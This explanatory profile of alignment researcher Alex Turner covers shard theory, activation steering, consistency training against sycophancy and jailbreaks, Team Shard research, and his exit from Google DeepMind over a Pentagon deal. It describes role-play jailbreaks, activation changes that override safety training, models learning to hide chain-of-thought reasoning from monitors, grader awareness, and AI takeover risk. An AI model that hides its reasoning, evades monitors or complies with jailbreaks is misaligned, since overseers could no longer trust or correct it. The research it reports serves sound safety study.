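Geoffrey Miller, citing behaviour genetics, objected that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people learn their values through reward. Shard theorists can reply that genes shape the reward circuitry and the way the brain learns, so inherited differences in either would lead to inherited differences in values. This reply makes the theory compatible with the evidence, but it explains values more by genes and less by the history of rewards that shard theory emphasizes.

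Chan sympathized with the project and praised its ambition. His main complaint was that nobody had defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network. The theory also didn't specify how much weight each shard has or how the shards' influences add up, so the strengths of 3, 2 and 1 in Ana's case are arbitrary.

He also doubted that designers could reliably produce the values they wanted by choosing what to reward and when. Small networks trained on identical data, differing only in their random starting points, had learned to do the same arithmetic using different numbers of internal frequencies. This gives his doubt some support, though networks that work differently inside can still behave alike.

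Nate Soares criticized Turner's plan for training an AI to care about diamonds. He thought it would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds rather than a generally capable system. Other critics thought shard theory offered too little that was new. In their view, it renamed an assumption that machine learning researchers often make, that a network is a collection of rules of thumb. Turner replied that he was interested in how such rules interlock and build up into intelligence.

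In October 2024, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but he agreed with much of the criticism that it was imprecise. He wished he had called it the "shard frame" instead of a theory and had set out his claims as separate propositions, which would have been easier to criticize. He also thought it fit chatbots less naturally than systems that act in an environment, because a chatbot's shards would be harder to guess.

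Turner had stopped developing the theory at the end of 2022, tired of arguing about it online. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, advised him to do something people didn't know how to do, then credit shard theory when they asked how he did it.

### The mouse and the cheese

Turner's team began with a network that other researchers had trained to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so the network could have learned to head for the cheese or for the corner, as with the coin in CoinRun. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. The team expected to find several goals inside the network, each active in different situations.

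To find the one concerned with cheese, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese. They recorded the activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally, at a layer partway through. They subtracted the second set from the first to get a "cheese vector", the difference the cheese made at that layer. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations while it was choosing moves. In an example Turner published, the unmodified mouse seemed torn between the cheese and the right side of the maze. The modified mouse ignored the cheese and went right.

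The team could also direct the mouse to a new place. One of the network's channels, a grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze, helped determine where the mouse headed. When they set a single activation in this channel to +5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze.

Turner took this as evidence that real networks develop several goals that depend on the situation. The results fit that description, since weakening one influence left another to control the network's behaviour. But they also fit a network with a single goal and an uncertain estimate of where that goal is. Such a network would combine its visual input with a learned bias towards placing the cheese at the top right. Removing the signal for cheese would leave only the bias, and changing a number on the map would change the estimate. To favour shards over this account, the researchers would need to show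 that the two influences formed separately and become active in different situations. The study also covered only one small network playing one game.

### Steering language models

After only a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. He and his team next tried it on GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, and called the method Activation Addition.

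To make a model's writing more loving, a researcher runs the word "Love" through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, then does the same with "Hate". Subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations gives a steering vector. The researcher multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer while the model responds to an ordinary prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

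GPT-2-XL represents each piece of text with 1,600 numbers at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same with three. If "Love" gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and "Hate" gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (0.8, 0, −0.2). Its second number is zero because the two words have the same value there. At a strength of 2, the researcher adds (1.6, 0, −0.4) to the activations the prompt produces.

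The team later tested Activation Addition on newer models, including LLaMA-3. The method achieved the best results then reported for turning negative text positive and making output less toxic, with little effect on unrelated tasks. It needed only one pair of prompts and no further training.

Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, before Turner's work on them. Their method used optimization to find a vector that would make the model produce a chosen sentence, and Activation Addition replaced that search with a subtraction. Neither method requires shard theory to be true, since a network could represent love and hate as directions in its activations without having anything like a shard. Critch's advice led to a useful technique, but the technique's success is weak evidence for the theory that led Turner to it.

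Dozens of papers built on the idea in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic brought it to a wide audience in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot with activations altered so that it kept bringing up the bridge. Steering hasn't worked for every purpose. Turner tried to use it to raise Gemini's benchmark scores and failed. By 2026 researchers were using steering to study particular behaviours, such as the small Qwen model's answers about shutdown. Developers also read activations without changing them. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used a monitor of this kind on Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled.

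### The 2023 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund supported both the theory and the move to experiments. In 2022 it gave Turner $31,500 to supplement a research fellowship, and it awarded two other researchers grants for work connected with shard theory, $100,000 to David Udell and $40,000 to Logan Smith.

Turner's largest grants came the following spring. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list $115,411 for his team's project on "writing new motivations into a policy network". The grant paid five people and covered travel and office space. They also list the $220,000 award for Turner to spend a year on shard theory and on the inner workings of systems trained by reinforcement learning. The fund had approved this second grant but not yet paid it when they wrote.

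Habryka again made the case for funding Turner while disagreeing with the direction of his research. He had never been very excited about the power-seeking theorems or shard theory, yet he thought the grants to Turner were probably "among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years". Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from approaches Habryka thought fruitless, and Habryka argued that funders should be especially keen to reward work that proves them partly wrong. He was more enthusiastic about steering vectors, which he considered an obvious thing to try and wanted many more people to work on. He regretted the formal style of the power-seeking papers, which he thought had led readers to overestimate their results.

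When setting stipends, Habryka usually started from what a researcher would earn in industry, less 30%, and he thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more to cover costs such as health insurance. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, run by the same grantmakers, acknowledged that Turner's stipend rate was on the high side and justified it by his earning potential and the quality of his earlier research. It also credited him with mentoring promising researchers and reported that the grant had already produced one paper.

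The fund's grant list has two smaller awards under Turner's name from the second quarter of 2023, one of $40,000 to prepare the interpretability and steering results for conference publication and one of $30,000 for five months of office space. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $40,000 grant for the same purpose but name Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, two of Turner's collaborators, as the recipients. The two $40,000 entries are almost certainly the same grant. The $30,000 appears to be separate from the office costs in the team's earlier grant, since the fund listed it in a later round with its own description. Counting each award once, the fund approved $405,411 for Turner and his collaborators in 2023.

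The publication grant paid outside writers to turn forum posts into academic papers. The managers hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous, and that the writers would spare senior researchers the work of meeting academic conventions. They worried that better steering could also make AI more profitable and speed up its development. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision. The grant led to two preprints, one on the maze network and one on Activation Addition, but neither had appeared in a journal or at a conference when Zhang and colleagues reported on the grant. By then Turner was at Google DeepMind, having joined before his one-year stipend ended.

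## What did Turner do at Google DeepMind, and why did he leave?

Turner finished his doctorate at Oregon State in 2022. He had interned for several summers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, and he also completed a postdoc there. After a period of independent work, which the fund partly paid for, he joined Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team in November 2023.

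While at the company, he continued to mentor junior researchers in MATS, a training programme for people entering alignment research. His MATS group was called Team Shard. On his website, he lists the group's projects separately from his own research.

### Training a model to be consistent

At Google DeepMind, Turner and his colleague Mark Kurzeja tried to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by steering it, but failed. Steering had worked best for changing the tone of a model's writing. A higher benchmark score requires more correct answers to many unrelated questions, and there may be no single direction in a model's activations that produces them.

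Their next project also involved activations. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treated both problems as failures of consistency, since in each case the model already has a good response and irrelevant text changes it. A sycophantic model may answer a question correctly when someone asks it plainly, but wrongly when the user hints at a different answer. In a jailbreak, the model grants a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse because the user has added some other text, such as an instruction to play a genius who never declines a question.

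They began with pairs of prompts, one clean and one wrapped. A clean prompt might ask for the sum of 2 and 2 and offer two answers. The wrapped version asks the same question, but the user first mentions liking the wrong answer. For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused in the clean version but answered in the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

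They then compared two ways of training the model to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one. Output matching, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, records the model's response to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt. Activation matching, which was new, works on the numbers inside the network:

penalty = average of ‖activations on wrapped prompt − activations on clean prompt‖²

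The double bars and the square mean squaring each difference and adding the results. If the clean prompt produces activations (1, 0, 2) at some point in the network and the wrapped prompt produces (1, 2, 1), the squared differences are 0, 4 and 1, and the penalty there is 5. Training lowers the average penalty across all the layers. The clean activations come from the model before training and stay fixed, so only the wrapped ones change. The researchers compared activations only over the text that ends both prompts, because training on every position was unstable.

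Before training anything this way, they tested whether changing the activations would reduce sycophancy. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, wrapped questions and overwrote its activations with those from the clean versions. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

Both training methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model, resisted the user's wrong suggestion 68% of the time before training and about 80% of the time after either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve because it started at 86%. Output matching raised this to 89%, and activation matching made no clear difference.

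The results differed more on jailbreaks. The table gives the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and WildJailbreak.

| Training | Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks that worked, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
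| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Copying an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Output matching stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Averaged over the two sets of harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from about 6% to about 25%. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because the researchers chose harmless requests that look dangerous. The sample was also small, at 191 requests. Irpan and colleagues expected that the standard practice of adding such requests to the training data would fix most of the problem, but they did not test this.

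They had also hoped to show that a model learns better from its own answers than from an older model's. The sycophancy experiments gave strong evidence for this. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when they trained it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, but only to 89.1% with output matching. In the jailbreak experiments, answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash gave somewhat less protection but also led to fewer needless refusals (bottom row of the table). The researchers suggested that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been old enough for its answers to do harm.

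Turner and his colleagues had expected activation matching either to be too difficult or to work much better than output matching, and neither happened. In a test on a smaller Gemma model, output matching made the answers to the clean and wrapped prompts more alike but pushed the activations further apart, so a model can learn to behave consistently without processing the two prompts in the same way. Output matching is easier for developers to adopt because it needs no access to activations. Neither method teaches a model good behaviour it lacks, and if the model responds unsafely to the clean prompt, training could make it consistently unsafe.

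### Research by Team Shard

The work Turner mentored addressed his older question of how goals form inside networks more directly. His team had looked for goals in the maze network after training. Gradient routing, which Team Shard developed in summer 2024, lets developers choose in advance where a network learns something.

In ordinary training, any example can change any of the network's parameters. Gradient routing multiplies each parameter's proposed change by a number that depends on the example. The set of these numbers is called a mask. Suppose a network has four parameters, and an example would normally change them by 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. With a mask of (0, 0, 1, 1), only the last two change, by 0.5 and 0.1. If the developers apply this mask to every text about virology, the network should store its knowledge of virology in those two parameters. The developers can then delete those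 parameters and keep the rest of the network.

The team found that the method worked even when they applied masks to only a limited, somewhat arbitrary part of the relevant data. This matters because nobody could label every dangerous passage in a large model's training text. The team also used the method on an agent trained by reward, confining different behaviours to different parts of its network. This partly answers the complaint that shard theory had no procedure for finding a shard, since a developer who decides where a behaviour forms doesn't have to search for it. But developers would have no mask for a goal that nobody anticipated.

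Other Team Shard projects dealt with abilities and behaviours that training leaves hidden. One group searched for changes to a model's early activations that had the largest effects later in the network, and found some that overrode the model's safety training. Another group studied unlearning, which is meant to remove a dangerous ability but often only suppresses it. They found that training a fresh network to imitate the model after unlearning made the ability much harder to restore.

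In summer 2025, Team Shard studied the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers read it for signs of deception, and many avoid penalizing what they find because the model might learn to hide its reasoning. The team showed that penalizing only bad answers can also teach a model to hide its reasoning. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may do the same with its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so rewarding those answers reinforces it. The team proposed two remedies, which made the reasoning more informative in two of three settings without hurting performance.

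### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 Turner began campaigning inside Google, at first against its sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had shot and killed two people in January. He soon shifted his focus to the Pentagon, which was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its contract's limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed a deal that it said protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes.

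In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay he published on July 15, Turner describes the counteroffer he wanted Google to make. He wrote a 25-page proposal in his own time and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. The proposal ruled out untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-person review body, including two people from Google Cloud, would advise on contracts and could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but the company would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff.

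On April 1 he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner spoke to people who worked for them but says he never received an assessment. On April 27, news broke that Google had signed a classified agreement. *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that around 600 Google employees opposed the deal. Turner had signed a letter against it, although he thought its demand that Google refuse all classified work set the wrong limit.

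By Turner's account, the agreement has wording about what the AI "should not" be used for but no binding limit on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He left on June 9, partly because of the deal. He had already wondered in February whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, but he thinks he would have stayed a few more months without the deal.

Most of his objections are about ethics and the law, but one concerns alignment. He expects any credible argument that an advanced Gemini model is safe to rely heavily on people reading its chain of thought. Google's staff could not read it on a classified military network, and by default the military would have nobody trained to do so. A deceptive AI system would then face weak oversight in a place with access to powerful people and equipment.

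Managers had reassured employees that the Pentagon would get only "API access", which normally means sending requests to a model that the provider runs and can monitor. Turner guesses that Google would instead install servers inside the military's own network, with no connection back to the company. If he is right, Google couldn't monitor the model, but the military still could, as he acknowledges. He hopes the military will develop the expertise to do so with help from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

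### Hassabis's case, and Turner's reply

Hassabis has said that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 barred military and intelligence uses of its technology, and in 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 he co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles that dropped Google's earlier bans on weapons and surveillance. He later said that the principles had not changed. He says the test is whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and he argues that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

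There is a reasonable case for this. Judging each project separately can allow uses that a blanket ban would block, such as missile defence, which Turner's proposal also permitted. Google's ethics review has sometimes stopped projects, and the company dropped a bid for a drone contract. A defender could also argue that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful military uses are acceptable.

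Turner replies that nobody can weigh the harms of a use they don't know about. Google could review the drone contract because its purpose was clear, but under a classified agreement that allows any lawful use, it may never learn how Gemini is being used. He also thinks "lawful" permits too much, because legislators wrote surveillance law before AI could analyse information about whole populations.

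Turner and Hassabis also disagree about how to govern a company like DeepMind. Hassabis once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Hassabis came to doubt that a board would do the right thing under pressure. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes him as deciding to build "real trust" instead and to stay in a position to help decide safety questions. Turner answers that Hassabis won no binding limits in the Pentagon deal this way.

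That is some evidence against relying on having influence from the inside, but outsiders can't know what Google would have signed without Hassabis. Turner grants that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal. In that case, he wanted Google to walk away, which he thinks would have encouraged other technology companies to resist.

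Turner had hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign over the deal. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge and a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner infers from the contract that Dean didn't threaten to resign, but he doesn't know. Dean left Google in August 2026 and did not publicly link his departure to the deal. That month Hassabis also began handing over day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Turner concluded that society can't count on well-meaning people to hold firm, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

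### Warnings about extinction

In July Turner was unemployed. He kept writing and speaking about AI risk. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that in a Guardian essay on September 14 he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. On October 23, at a summit in New Delhi organized by the broadcaster NDTV, he gave the same odds that AI would kill humanity within ten years.

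These predictions differ because an AI system could take control without killing everyone, and the September passage set no time limit. He used one figure for both, which suggests that it roughly indicates how worried he is. He called it an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety, not the output of a formal model. No one could calculate such a number from his power-seeking theorems.

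At the summit he proposed slowing the largest training runs at the leading companies, because researchers may struggle to predict what those runs will produce or to keep the resulting systems aligned. He also worried about competition between companies and about using AI to monitor AI, according to an October 2026 report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran. Under his proposal, smaller labs and businesses could carry on, including an Indian startup that makes an assistant for farmers. If the slowdown were voluntary, it would depend on the leading companies keeping a costly promise while competing with one another. He had said in July that they could not be trusted to keep that kind of promise.
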